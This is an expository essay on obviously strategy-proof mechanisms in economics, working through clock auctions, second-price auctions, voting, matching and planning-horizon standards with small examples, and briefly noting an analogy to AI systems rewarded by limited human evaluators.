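# Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms and bounded evaluators

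## Mechanisms, dominant strategies and the limits of players

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. A mechanism is a set of rules, written as a game, that turns participants' actions into an outcome, such as who wins a radio licence, which hospital hires which graduate, or which child goes to which school. Economists have written such rules for real institutions since the 1990s. Their early work included auctions of broadcast spectrum and a reform of the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs (Li, 2024, *Designing Simple Mechanisms*). Participants in such institutions often fail to see which choice serves them best. One remedy is to look for rules under which the best choice is obvious, an idea that *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) made precise.

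The idea grew out of a puzzle about two auctions. In one, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the other, bidders drop out as the price rises, and the last one left pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. In theory, the incentives are the same. But Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, ran both formats in the laboratory and got different results. Prices in the rising-price auctions fit the theory well after a short period of learning, while prices in the sealed auctions stayed above the predicted level. According to Li, the price exactly matched the prediction in 76 percent of the rising-price auctions and in at most 20 percent of the sealed ones.

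### One small auction, written as a game

A seller has one bicycle and two bidders, Ann and Ben. The seller is the designer, who chooses the rules and has their own goal, in this case money. Ann and Ben are the players. The bicycle is worth $10 to Ann. This value is her type, the private information she brings to the game. Her payoff is $10 minus the price she pays if she gets the bicycle, and zero if she doesn't. Ben also has a type, which neither Ann nor the seller knows.

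Economists draw a mechanism as a game tree that starts from a single point. Each point before the end of the game belongs to one player or to chance, and the branches leaving it are the possible actions. Every path ends in an outcome, which here is who has the bicycle and who paid what. An information set is a group of points that a player cannot tell apart when choosing, so it represents what the player knows at that moment.

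Suppose the sealed bids are whole dollars from 0 to 15, and the tree puts Ann's move first, though putting Ben first would make no real difference. Sixteen branches leave the starting point, and each leads to a point where Ben must bid. Ben has not seen Ann's bid, so all sixteen points form one information set. In the rising-price version, the seller calls out $1, $2, $3 and so on, and at each price asks Ann and then Ben whether to stay or quit for good. When the seller asks Ann at $7, Ann knows that Ben is still in and that she has stayed at every earlier price. Each question is now a separate information set.

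A strategy is a complete plan, with one action for every information set at which the player might have to move. In the sealed auction Ann has one such set, so her strategy is a number. In the rising-price auction it is a list of instructions (stay at $1, stay at $2, and so on), including some for prices the game may never reach.

But since quitting is final, any such list is equivalent to a single quitting price. The bidder with the higher quitting price wins and pays the other's, give or take the size of a step. Choosing when to quit therefore amounts to choosing a sealed bid, and in this sense the two auctions are equivalent. Li notes that the equivalence holds only if bidders use cut-off strategies, in which each sticks to a fixed quitting price. With three or more bidders, Ann could also let her exit depend on when the others leave, and no sealed bid corresponds to that.

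### Why bidding one's value is dominant

William Vickrey proposed the second-price sealed-bid auction in 1961, though stamp dealers had used it as early as 1893. Its attraction is that Ann should simply bid $10. Comparing three of her possible bids, first against a rival bid of $8 and then against one of $12, shows why.

| Ann's bid | Ben bids $8 | Ben bids $12 |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | loses, payoff 0 | loses, payoff 0 |
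| $10 | wins, pays 8, payoff 2 | loses, payoff 0 |
| $13 | wins, pays 8, payoff 2 | wins, pays 12, payoff −2 |

A bid of $10 is at least as good as the others in both columns. If she bids low, she misses a bargain when Ben bids $8, and if she bids high, she overpays for the bicycle when he bids $12.

In general, let *v* be Ann's value, *b* her bid and *r* the highest rival bid. Her bid affects whether she wins, but if she wins she pays *r* whatever she bid. Her payoff is therefore *v* − *r* when *b* is above *r*, and 0 when *b* is below it. The most she can get against any given *r* is the larger of *v* − *r* and 0. Bidding *v* always gets her that amount, because she then wins when *r* is below *v* and loses when *r* is above *v*. If *r* equals *v*, her payoff is 0 whether she wins or loses.

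A strategy like this, which does at least as well as any other whatever the other players do, is called a dominant strategy. It need not do strictly better every time. Against a rival bid of $8, for example, bids of $9 and $10 do equally well. The argument didn't depend on Ann's value being $10, so every type of every bidder has a dominant strategy. A mechanism with this property is called strategy-proof. If each player only reports a type, strategy-proofness means that honest reporting is always a best response.

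### What a player may be unable to do

The proof takes only a few lines, but laboratory subjects still don't bid the way it shows is best. Economists have asked which reasoning skill is missing. *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* (Li and Dworczak 2020) distinguishes three: predicting what others will do, reasoning contingently, and foreseeing one's own moves. For each skill, there is a class of mechanisms in which players don't need it. The first author is Jiangtao Li, not Shengwu Li, who wrote the 2017 paper.

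Ann needs to predict Ben's bid if the seller changes one rule and makes the winner pay her own bid. Bidding $10 now guarantees her a payoff of zero, so she has to bid less. Suppose Ben's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20 and Ann expects him to bid half of it. A bid of *b*, up to 10, then wins with probability *b*/10 and brings an expected gain of (10 − *b*) × *b*/10, which is largest at *b* = 5. *Independent Private Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993) gives a general formula for bidders who care only about average gain and whose values are spread evenly from zero. With *N* bidders, each should bid her value times (*N* − 1)/*N*, so with ten bidders Ann should bid $9. This assumes that the others follow the formula too. If Ann learned that Ben never bids above $4, she would do better to bid $4.01 than $5.

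*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) notes that players in a strategy-proof mechanism need not think about each other's motives or rationality. It also shows that other mechanisms differ in how much prediction they require. When a buyer and a seller name prices simultaneously and trade at a price in between, the seller wants to guess the buyer's offer, which depends on the buyer's guess about the seller, and so on, potentially without end. If instead the seller names a price, subject to a cap, and the buyer takes it or leaves it, the buyer's decision is easy and the seller needs only to estimate what the buyer would pay. The seller still has no dominant strategy, but no longer has to reason about the buyer's guesses.

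Bidders in a sealed second-price auction need contingent reasoning, which means comparing their options case by case, holding fixed in each case what the others do. Without it Ann might think, "If I bid $10 I may lose. If I bid $11 I may get the bicycle for $6. So $11 is worth a try." Both premises are true, but she has missed that whenever $11 would win at $6, $10 would too. The extra dollar changes the result only when Ben's bid is between $10 and $11, and winning then would leave her worse off. Kagel and Levin explain overbidding in much this way. In their account, the dominant strategy is "not transparent" because finding it means asking what a higher bid gains compared with bidding one's value, and subjects apparently don't ask this naturally.

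In the rising-price auction, Ann doesn't need to compare outcomes case by case. At $7, quitting guarantees her zero, while staying with a plan to quit at $10 never leaves her below zero. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every type has a strategy like hers, whose worst outcome, from any point where a deviation first departs from it, is at least as good as the deviation's best outcome.

Staying in at $7 is safe, though, only if Ann can count on herself to quit at $10. Otherwise, she might end up paying $14. With a rising price, Ann no longer needs one kind of reasoning, but she has to plan a sequence of future moves.

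Planning one's own later moves takes little effort when buying a bicycle, but it can take a great deal in other games. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) gives an example from chess. If White can force a win, the winning strategy counts as obviously dominant, because it wins against every reply and no deviation can do better than win. Yet a player would not find it obvious, because it may depend on a long chain of White's own later moves. Pycia and Troyan therefore define strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, a stricter standard under which the worst case also covers what the player herself may do later. A posted price meets this standard. The seller offers Ann the bicycle for $7, she answers yes or no, and she has no later moves to plan.

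The three standards are nested. With a posted price, Ann also doesn't need to predict Ben or use contingent reasoning, and with a rising price she doesn't need to predict him. None of the standards covers everything that makes a game hard. Börgers and Li mention the number of available strategies, a complicated link between actions and outcomes, and how easily people can learn by playing repeatedly.

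### Why designers want simplicity

Participating in a mechanism takes less effort when the rules are simple. Vickrey recommended his auction for its "considerable saving in mental strain". A bidder with a dominant strategy also has no reason to spend money finding out what her rivals will bid. Li notes that if simple auctions attract more participants, they can also bring in more revenue than complicated auctions that are optimal in theory.

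Fairness is another reason to make the best strategy plain to everyone, since skilled tacticians then have less of an advantage. Under school-choice rules without dominant strategies, children can lose places because their parents are poor tacticians.

Participants might reasonably doubt a designer who tells them that honesty is their best policy. The medical clearinghouse once told applicants that reporting their true preferences was in their interest when it was not, and Google made a similar false claim about its auction of advertising space in its advertising material. Li takes both for honest mistakes. A seller might also cheat. In a sealed auction Ann sees only her own bid, so a seller holding bids of $10 and $8 could pretend that the second-highest was $9.90. If Ann suspects this, bidding her full value no longer looks wise. In the rising-price auction, staying until $10 and then quitting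 remains her best course however the seller produces the competition, even if Ben does not exist.

Another advantage is predictable play. A seller who knows that everyone will stay in an auction until the price reaches their value can work out what the auction will earn and use that to set a minimum price. If bidders are confused, she has no basis for this calculation. Pycia and Troyan add that designing a simpler mechanism requires less information about what participants believe.

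Economists dispute this appeal to predictability. In a revision of their paper under the same title, Li and Dworczak (2024) call a mechanism simple if every type can identify its best strategy, given an assumed level of reasoning, and complex otherwise. They grant that a designer who chooses a complex mechanism loses the ability to predict play, but argue that she may still get a higher payoff when players are confused, in some settings no matter how they resolve their confusion. Simplicity also limits what a designer can achieve. Pycia and Troyan show that the less far ahead players can plan, the fewer outcomes she can bring about with rules that are simple for them.

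Views differ on whether a designer who faces limited players should use only mechanisms that those players can solve. One view is that the best strategy should be obvious, a second is that players should not have to plan ahead either, and a third is that the answer depends on the setting and on what the designer wants. The question is different in AI oversight, when a developer rewards an AI system according to a human evaluator's scores. The developer is the designer and the system is a player, but the limited party is often the evaluator, who may be able to check only part of an answer or may judge it wrongly. The economic theory is about players who reason poorly, so applying it to an evaluator who reasons poorly requires a separate argument from the definitions.

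## The view that the best strategy should be obvious

A designer who wants the best strategy to be obvious needs a test for obviousness. Li proposed one in 2017 that compares a strategy's worst outcome with a deviation's best outcome, starting from the point where the two first diverge. The test uses only the ordinary game tree.

### The definition

Call the strategy *S* and the deviation *S′*. An information set *I* is an earliest point of departure if the two choose different actions there and play can reach *I* under either one. Let *u*(*h*, *S*, *o*, *d*) be the player's payoff when play continues from point *h*, she follows *S*, the other players follow strategies *o*, and chance moves turn out as *d*. In a finite game, *S* is obviously dominant for her type if, for every *S′* and every earliest point of departure *I*,

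max *u*(*h*, *S′*, *o*, *d*) ≤ min *u*(*h*, *S*, *o*, *d*),

where the maximum and the minimum each run over all points *h* in *I*, all *o* and all *d*. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, or OSP, if every type of every player has such a strategy.

To check ordinary dominance, a player compares *S* with *S′* while holding the other players' behaviour fixed, and repeats this for each way they might behave. To check obvious dominance, she compares the worst outcome she could get from *S* with the best she could get from *S′*. If *S* passes this stricter test, it also does at least as well as *S′* in every case, so every OSP mechanism is strategy-proof.

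Li shows that OSP mechanisms also resist some collusion, since no group of players can deviate together and all end up strictly better off. If a group could, one member would be the first on the path of play to depart from her obviously dominant strategy. Because she gains from what follows, one possible outcome of deviating at that point would be better for her than one possible outcome of keeping to her strategy, which the definition of obvious dominance rules out.

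### A bidder with a value of $10

Ann, whose value for the bicycle is $10, moves only once in the sealed second-price auction, so any two bids diverge at that move. If she bids $10 and Ben bids $15, she loses and her payoff is 0. If she bids $12 and Ben bids zero, she gets the bicycle free and her payoff is 10. The best outcome of bidding $12 is better than the worst outcome of bidding honestly, so the honest bid fails the test. It fails against lower bids too, since a bid of $4 would also get her the bicycle free if Ben bid zero.

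This comparison assumes a different bid from Ben in each case. If Ben bids zero, Ann would also win the bicycle for free by bidding $10. But to notice this, she has to use contingent reasoning, holding Ben's bid fixed while she changes her own.

In the rising-price auction, often called an ascending clock auction, let Ann plan to stay at every price up to $10 and quit at $11. (She could equally well quit at $10, since paying $10 for a bicycle worth $10 gains her nothing.)

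| Price called | Ann's plan | Payoffs still possible under the plan | Deviation | Payoffs still possible under the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | stay | 0 to 5 | quit | 0 |
| $10 | stay | 0 | quit | 0 |
| $11 | quit | 0 | stay | 0 or a loss |

At $5, the plan brings her 5 if Ben quits at once and 0 if he outlasts her, while quitting brings 0 for certain. The plan's worst payoff equals the best she can get by quitting, which is enough. At $10, she has nothing to gain or lose either way. At $11, quitting brings 0. Staying brings −1 if Ben then quits, a larger loss if he quits later, and 0 only if she drops out before he does. The same reasoning covers the other prices, so the plan passes the test.

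The timing of the comparison matters. If Ann compared her plan with "quit at $5" before the auction began, her plan would fail the test. Its worst payoff would still be 0, while "quit at $5" could win her the bicycle for $1 if Ben dropped out immediately, a payoff of 9. But the two strategies are identical until the price reaches $5, so an early exit by Ben is no reason to prefer either of them. Li contrasts his definition with O-solvability, an older concept from computer science that also compares worst cases with best cases but has no points of departure. Neither auction is O-solvable.

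Ann's plan passes on two conditions. First, she must be sure that she will quit when the price reaches $11. Pycia and Troyan drop this assumption in their stricter standard. Second, the seller alone must control the price, because bidders who could make it jump would have more options to compare.

### What a player can see without contingent reasoning

Li justifies calling this inequality "obvious" with a theorem about a player who can list the outcomes that might follow each of her plans but cannot match them up case by case. He illustrates the problem with two small games. Player 1 likes outcome A best, then B, then C, then D. She chooses L or R, and player 2 chooses l or r.

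| | Game 1, if 2 plays l | Game 1, if 2 plays r | Game 2, if 2 plays l | Game 2, if 2 plays r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plays L | A | C | A | C |
| 1 plays R | B | D | D | B |

In game 1, L is dominant, because A is better than B and C is better than D. In game 2, L isn't dominant, because R is better when player 2 plays r. A player who knows only that L leads to A or C, and that R leads to B or D, can't tell the two games apart, so she can't see that L is dominant even when she is playing game 1.

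To generalize this, Li defines a player's experience as the sequence of information sets at which she has had to move, together with the actions she took. Two mechanisms are indistinguishable to her if, after relabelling, they can give her the same experiences and the same outcomes can follow each experience. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant in a mechanism if and only if it is dominant in every mechanism she cannot distinguish from it. For one direction of the proof, Li takes a strategy that fails the test for obvious dominance at some point and builds an indistinguishable game in which following the strategy leads to its worst possible outcome and deviating leads to the best possible outcome of the deviation, so the player does better by deviating.

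Sealed auctions show how such a confusion could arise. In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. To Ann, it looks just like a second-price auction, since in both she either wins and pays at most her bid, or loses and pays nothing. But in a third-price auction, bidding above one's value can be profitable. A bidder who mistakes a second-price auction for a third-price one will overbid, which is reasonable given her mistake.

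Many behavioural theories describe players who understand the rules but misjudge each other. These theories mostly predict no errors in a strategy-proof mechanism, because a dominant strategy is best whatever the others do. Li's theorem covers a different kind of mistake, in which a player misunderstands how the others' actions affect the outcome. She is otherwise very capable, since she knows everything each of her plans could lead to, however many moves it takes.

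### Promises that a player can check

OSP mechanisms can also be described by the promises a planner can make to the players, without reference to anyone's reasoning. In this description, the planner talks to the players privately, one at a time. She asks a player a question with a list of permitted replies, and after hearing the reply she either asks another question or announces the outcome. She can promise each player that she will behave in a certain way, but only if that player could detect a broken promise from their own conversation and the final outcome. Li calls such a promise a bilateral commitment.

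A choice rule states which outcome should follow from each combination of types. Li proves that a planner can carry out a choice rule with bilateral commitments alone if and only if the rule has an OSP mechanism. Under these commitments, each player's strategy must be best whatever the other players do and whatever the planner does within her promise to that player.

In the sealed auction, Ann cannot check the second-highest bid, so the seller can promise only that she will pay no more than her bid if she wins and nothing if she loses. With that promise alone, a bid of $10 may be a mistake. In the clock auction, the seller promises that Ann will pay nothing if she quits, and that after each "stay" she will either get the bicycle at the price just called or hear a higher one. Ann can check all of this, and it is all she needs to know. A planner who can make only bilateral commitments cannot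 commit to the order in which she approaches the players, because none of them can observe it.

The two theorems are closely linked. If the planner promises Ann only what Ann can check, the planner is in effect promising to run one of a set of mechanisms that Ann cannot tell apart, so Ann needs a strategy that is dominant in all of them.

### Personal-clock auctions

In a binary allocation problem, each player ends up either in or out, for example by getting an item or not, or by selling a licence or keeping it. Li shows that when each player's type is a single number from a continuous range, every OSP mechanism becomes a personal-clock auction once the designer deletes the branches that no type would ever follow. Conversely, every personal-clock auction is an OSP mechanism for some rule about who is in and who is out.

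In a personal-clock auction, a player chooses between a fixed fallback and a tentative offer that can only get worse for her. A buyer's fallback is to leave with nothing, and her offer is to buy at a rising price. A seller's fallback is to keep the item, and her offer is to sell at a falling price. Whenever the offer gets worse, the player can take the fallback.

Within these limits the designer has considerable freedom. Each player can have her own prices, which may depend on what the others do. Buyers and sellers can take part in the same mechanism. The designer may tell players as much as she likes about the play so far, and may force a player out as long as that player receives her fallback. The ordinary clock auction is a special case. According to Li's 2024 survey, it is the only OSP format if the item must go to the bidder who values it most and only the winner may pay.

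The United States Federal Communications Commission used a seller's clock in its spectrum auction of 2017, which sold $19.8 billion of rights. It first had to buy out television stations to free up frequencies. Each station received an opening offer and could quit the auction and stay on the air. If it continued, the commission either bought its rights at that price or made a lower offer. Interference between stations determined which ones the commission could do without, a problem that Li describes as a graph with up to 3,000 nodes and 2.7 million links. Most bidders lacked the computing power to check whether the algorithms were running as intended, but they could still see that they should quit once the offer fell below the value of staying on the air.

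Real prices and bids come in steps, so a result that assumes a continuous range does not cover them. *Two-way Greedy* (Ferraioli, Penna and Ventre, 2020) proves a similar result for finite sets of types, stated in terms of algorithms. A forward greedy algorithm builds a solution by adding the most promising candidate at each step, and a reverse greedy algorithm removes the least promising until the rest form an acceptable solution. An OSP mechanism for a binary problem can use one direction for some players and the other for the rest. It cannot switch direction for a player midway unless the answers so far have settled the outcome for all but one of her remaining types.

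### Chance counts as another player

The maximum and minimum in the definition run over chance moves as well as the other players' strategies. A player checking for obvious dominance therefore doesn't weigh chance draws by their probability, as they would under ordinary dominance. Any possible bad draw counts in full, even if its probability is one in a million.

At the posted price of $7, saying yes to the bicycle brings Ann 3 and saying no brings her 0, so saying yes is obviously dominant. Suppose instead that one bicycle in a thousand has a cracked frame and is worthless, and Ann cannot tell which. Saying yes then brings her 3 with probability 0.999 and −7 with probability 0.001, an average of 2.99. If she cares about her average payoff, saying yes is still dominant. But it is no longer obviously dominant, because its worst payoff, −7, is less than the 0 she gets from saying no. Saying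 no isn't obviously dominant either, because saying yes might bring her 3. Making cracked frames rarer would not make saying yes obviously dominant unless it eliminated them.

Li gives an example in which the random element is part of the rules. A designer distributes several goods without using money by putting the participants in a random order and giving each her favourite among the goods that remain. The mechanism is OSP if the designer approaches people one by one and lets them pick, but not if she collects ranked lists and then draws the order. Suppose Ann prefers the bicycle to the radio and the radio to the lamp. If she lists them honestly, she may come last and get the lamp. If she puts the radio on top and comes first, she gets the radio. The random draw is enough to keep honesty from being obviously dominant, even if Ann knows that Ben has listed the bicycle first and Carol the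 radio.

Li's definition can avoid this because it allows outcomes to be lotteries, provided the planner holds a single public draw at the end of the mechanism and the players can observe and verify it. If the cracked frame came from such a draw, Ann could treat "a bicycle with a 0.1 percent chance of a cracked frame" as one outcome worth 2.99, and yes would be obviously dominant again. So whether a mechanism is OSP can depend on whether a random event counts as a move within the game or as part of the outcome.

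### Voting

Many game trees can implement the same choice rule, so proving that a rule has no OSP mechanism requires ruling out all of them. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) made this easier by showing that if a rule has any OSP mechanism, it has one in which players take turns in public and each answer narrows down that player's type. It is therefore often enough to look at the first player who has a real choice.

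Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol decide by majority whether to turn an empty lot into a playground or a car park. Ann wants the playground. Voting for it is a dominant strategy, because her vote matters only when the other two disagree, and then it gets her what she wants. An OSP mechanism for this rule must ask someone the first real question, and we can assume it is Ann because the rule treats all three alike. She has only two types, so the question amounts to asking which option she prefers.

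If Ann answers "playground", the worst case is that Ben and Carol both want the car park, and the car park wins. If she answers "car park", the best case is that Ben and Carol both want the playground, and the playground wins. Honesty therefore fails the test, because its worst outcome is worse for Ann than the best outcome of lying. Whoever answers first is in the same position, so changing the order of the questions can't help, and majority rule among three people has no OSP mechanism.

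Bade and Gonczarowski show that the same happens with every supermajority rule except unanimity. Suppose the playground needs unanimous support, and the designer asks each person in turn whether to veto it. If Ann wants the car park, she can get it by vetoing. If she wants the playground, the worst that can happen if she doesn't veto is that she gets the car park, which a veto would have given her anyway. More generally, an OSP mechanism that can produce either of two options asks people in sequence. Each person may impose one particular option or pass the decision on, and the last person chooses between the two.

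Suppose a rule must never pick an option when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. With three or more options and no limits on what people may prefer, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that only dictatorship meets this condition and is strategy-proof, even without requiring OSP. Economists get around the theorem by restricting preferences. For example, suppose the options lie on a line, and each voter has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Choosing the median of the voters' ideal points is then strategy-proof, but with three or more voters it is not OSP, for much the same reason that majority voting is not.

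Bade and Gonczarowski call the rules that remain possible on such a line dictatorships with safeguards against extremism. One person chooses freely within a central range but needs the consent of others to go beyond it, and the further she goes, the more people have to agree. An extreme case is the rule that picks the lowest ideal point. If the line has a lowest point, the designer can carry out this rule by counting upwards from there until somebody says stop, much as in a clock auction.

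### Auctions of several goods

A clock auction for one good is obviously strategy-proof, but clock auctions held in sequence for two goods need not be. In an example from Bade and Gonczarowski, a clock auction for a bottle of wine precedes one for a violin. Suppose Ann values the wine at $4 and the violin at $10, and the other violin bidders know nothing of the wine auction. When the price of the wine is $3, she must decide whether to stay in. If she drops out, the best case is that nobody else wants the violin and she gets it free, for a payoff of 10. If she stays in, the worst case is that she gets neither good, for a payoff of 0. Staying in is therefore not obviously dominant, even though her choice about the wine doesn't affect her chances of winning the violin.

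Bade and Gonczarowski prove that with more than one good, no OSP auction in which losers pay nothing can always give the goods to those who value them most. This holds even when each bidder's value for two goods is the sum of her values for each. They call OSP "highly restrictive", and the example of the wine and the violin shows why the restriction can look excessive. A bidder seems unlikely to give up cheap wine in the hope of a free violin. Most people would probably treat the two auctions as separate problems, which Li's player cannot do.

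### Matching

Clearinghouses that match graduates to hospitals, or children to schools, usually aim for a stable matching, in which no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Many use deferred acceptance, in which applicants propose to hospitals in order of preference and each hospital keeps the best proposals it has received so far. Ranking hospitals honestly is a dominant strategy for the applicants.

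*Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) shows that, in general, no stable matching procedure can make it obvious that honesty is the best strategy. With at least three participants on each side, there are hospital rankings for which no stable matching rule has an OSP mechanism. In a large market with random rankings, this is very likely. Adding chance to the procedure doesn't help. If honesty is obviously the best strategy across all possible draws, it remains so when the designer fixes every draw in advance, so a randomized OSP mechanism would yield a non-random one.

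The exception is a market in which the hospitals' rankings are similar enough. Rankings contain a cycle if one hospital puts applicant *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, while another puts *c* above *a*. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski construct an OSP mechanism for markets without cycles. If all hospitals agree, applicants pick in ranked order. If they disagree without a cycle, at most two of the remaining applicants are some hospital's first choice at any time. The mechanism asks these two whether their favourite hospital is among those that rank them first, and whoever says yes gets it. Some markets with cycles also have OSP mechanisms, but Ashlagi and Gonczarowski left the question of exactly which ones to later work.

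Ashlagi and Gonczarowski suggest that better explanations may therefore not prevent applicants' mistakes, and that clearinghouses need to earn applicants' trust. The theorem alone doesn't establish this. It rules out a procedure in which honesty passes Li's test, but an applicant might still follow a good argument for honesty that requires some contingent reasoning. In his survey, Li treats ways of explaining mechanisms as an important direction for research.

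Li found a similar failure in top trading cycles, a method by which people swap items they already own. Each person points to the owner of the item she wants most, and people who form a loop trade. Suppose Ann wants Ben's item most and Carol's second. If she points to Ben, Ben and Carol may want each other's items and trade, leaving Ann with her own. If she points to Carol instead, Carol may want Ann's item, and Ann gets her second choice. With three or more people, no OSP mechanism carries out the rule. No group can manipulate the rule to make every member better off, so resistance to collusion is not sufficient for OSP.

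### How much efficiency OSP can cost

If no OSP mechanism produces the best result, a designer can ask how close one can come. *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues, 2018) considers a buyer who wants the cheapest route between two points. Each link belongs to an owner who alone knows whether its cost is low or high. An OSP mechanism can always find the cheaper of two routes if one of them is a single link, but no OSP mechanism can if both have two links. Suppose the mechanism pays the high cost for each link it uses, and the first owner it asks has a low cost. If she admits this, she may still lose to a cheaper route. If she claims a high cost, she may still beat a more expensive route and make a profit. Other payment rules don't solve the problem.

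The same paper measures the loss in assigning identical jobs to machines of different speeds, when only each machine's owner knows its speed. If each machine has only two possible speeds, an OSP mechanism can find the best schedule. With three possible speeds, the best guarantee an OSP mechanism can give is a schedule within a factor of about √*n* of the best one for *n* machines. For 100 machines, the schedule could be about ten times as bad as the best one. To achieve this guarantee, the designer has to run a descending auction to find the slowest machines and then an ascending one to find the fastest. With only one kind of auction, the factor is *n*.

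In knapsack auctions, where the winners must fit within a limited capacity, the best known guarantee for OSP mechanisms involves a logarithmic loss. *Two-way Greedy* shows that essentially no OSP mechanism can improve on it. Requiring OSP can thus cause anything from no loss to a large one, and a small change in the problem, such as adding a third possible speed, can greatly change the loss.

### Checking a rule by computer

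*On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Golowich and Li, 2021) gives a fast algorithm for finding an OSP mechanism, even though the number of possible game trees grows exponentially with the number of types. The algorithm starts from a table that gives the payoff of every type of every player for each combination of reports. It looks for a yes-or-no question to one player for which every outcome of an honest answer is at least as good for her as every outcome of a lie. The answer splits the possible combinations of types into two groups, and the algorithm repeats the search within each group.

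A question that passes this test still passes when fewer types remain possible, so the algorithm never has to go back and try a different question. With finitely many types, a rule has an OSP mechanism if and only if the algorithm can always find a question that passes while more than one combination remains. For majority voting, no question passes even at the start.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the table. If a compact logical circuit replaces the table, the problem becomes co-NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for the hardest cases. But testing for ordinary strategy-proofness is then just as hard. Golowich and Li conclude that making a mechanism simple for its participants adds little to the computation its designer must do.

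### Weaker standards

Because OSP excludes so many mechanisms, economists have looked for standards between it and strategy-proofness. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2024) divides the players into groups. A player reasons case by case about the members of her own group, perhaps because they have talked beforehand, and uses worst and best cases for everyone else. The standard is ordinary strategy-proofness if all players form a single group, and OSP if each player is in a group of her own. A mechanism that meets the standard for one division into groups also meets it if some of the groups merge.

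Under this standard, the vote on the empty lot has a solution. Ann and Ben form one group and Carol forms another. Ann and Ben vote first, and Carol votes only if they disagree. Ann, who wants the playground, can now take Ben's vote as given. If he votes for the playground, her honest vote ensures that it wins. If he votes for the car park, her honest vote leaves the decision to Carol, while a vote for the car park would ensure that the car park wins. Voting honestly is at least as good for Ann in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to Ben. If Carol votes, she chooses the outcome.

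Other work relaxes strategy-proofness and requires only that a mechanism have no obvious manipulations. A profitable lie is obvious if its best case is better than honesty's best case, or its worst case is better than honesty's worst case. In a sealed auction where the winner pays her own bid, Ann's honest bid of $10 gains her $0 at best, while a bid of $5 can gain her $5, so the manipulation is obvious. Every strategy-proof mechanism, including the second-price auction, meets this requirement because it offers no profitable lies.

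## The view that players should not have to plan ahead

Ann's plan for the clock auction passes Li's test only because she relies on her own later behaviour. When she stays in at $5, she counts on quitting at $11. Pycia and Troyan object that OSP requires too much foresight. A player in an OSP mechanism can ignore how the others will respond, but she has to plan every move she may have to make and reason backwards from the last one. This planning is most of the difficulty in chess. Li grants the point in his survey and adds that real players often miss a forced win even in positions where a computer has found one.

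Pycia and Troyan therefore call a move simple only if it is right no matter what happens beyond the part of the future the player can plan.

### Planning horizons

At each information set where a player moves, her planning horizon is the collection of information sets she can plan for. It contains the one she is at and perhaps some of her own later ones, but none that belong to other players. A partial strategic plan names an action for each information set in the horizon. Such a plan is simply dominant at the current information set if, for every other action *a* she could take there,

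best payoff after *a* ≤ worst payoff under the plan.

The worst payoff is the minimum over the other players' moves, chance, and the player's own moves beyond her horizon. The best payoff is the maximum over everything that can follow *a*, including her own later moves. A mechanism meets the standard if every type of every player has a simply dominant plan at each information set she can reach by following her plans.

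Pycia and Troyan focus on players who can plan a fixed number *k* of their own moves ahead. With no limit on *k*, the standard is the same as OSP. With *k* = 1, they call a plan that meets the standard one-step dominant and the mechanism one-step simple (OSS). With *k* = 0, the player can plan only her current move. An action that meets the standard is then strongly obviously dominant, and the mechanism is strongly obviously strategy-proof (SOSP). With a shorter horizon, the worst case covers more of the player's own moves, so a mechanism that is simple for a given *k* is also simple for any larger *k*.

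Interest in short horizons predates this work. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of two fields that developed in parallel, active systems theorists have studied limited planning horizons since the 1980s, but they never formulated a standard like OSP.

### The clock at $5 and the price tag of $7

Suppose the clock can run up to $15, and the seller has just called $5. Ann, whose value is $10, must stay or quit.

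| Later moves Ann can plan | Standard | Her plan at $5 | Worst payoff under the plan | Best payoff from quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | OSP | stay up to $10, quit at $11 | 0 | 0 |
| one | OSS | stay now, quit at $6 | 0 | 0 |
| none | SOSP | stay now | −5 | 0 |

If Ann can't plan any later move, she has to allow that she might keep saying "stay" and end up buying the bicycle for $15, so staying is not strongly obviously dominant. Quitting isn't either, because it brings her 0, while staying could win her the bicycle at $5, a payoff of 5. So she has no simple move yet. At $11, quitting is a simple move, because it brings 0 and staying can't bring more.

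A take-it-or-leave-it price of $7 avoids the problem because Ann makes no later moves that could spoil either answer. It meets the SOSP standard whatever her value is.

Pycia and Troyan justify this use of the worst case as Li did for OSP, with a theorem about games that a player cannot tell apart. A plan is simply dominant if and only if it is dominant in every game that looks the same as the real one to a player who understands only the information sets in her horizon. To a player with no foresight, the clock auction looks the same as a game in which staying at $5 is a gamble, because a roulette wheel decides when she quits once she has said "stay".

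### Looking one step ahead

Ann's one-step plan in the table is odd because she won't carry it out. At $5 she plans to quit at $6. When the price reaches $6, she reasons in the same way again, stays, and plans to quit at $7. She quits only when the price goes above $10. An ordinary strategy doesn't allow such changes of mind, so Pycia and Troyan speak of plans instead. In their view, Ann need not be irrational or even mistaken about herself. She may know that she will revise the plan, and use it only as an argument that staying now is at least as good as quitting now. They describe this style of choice with a phrase from the decision theorist Leonard Savage, "you can cross that bridge when you come to it".

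The argument still requires Ann to trust herself to make her next move as planned. If she gets carried away in auctions and might fail to quit at $6 even when she means to, her one-step plan guarantees her nothing. SOSP mechanisms are safe for people like that, and for anyone who may choose the wrong move by mistake or whose preferences change between decisions.

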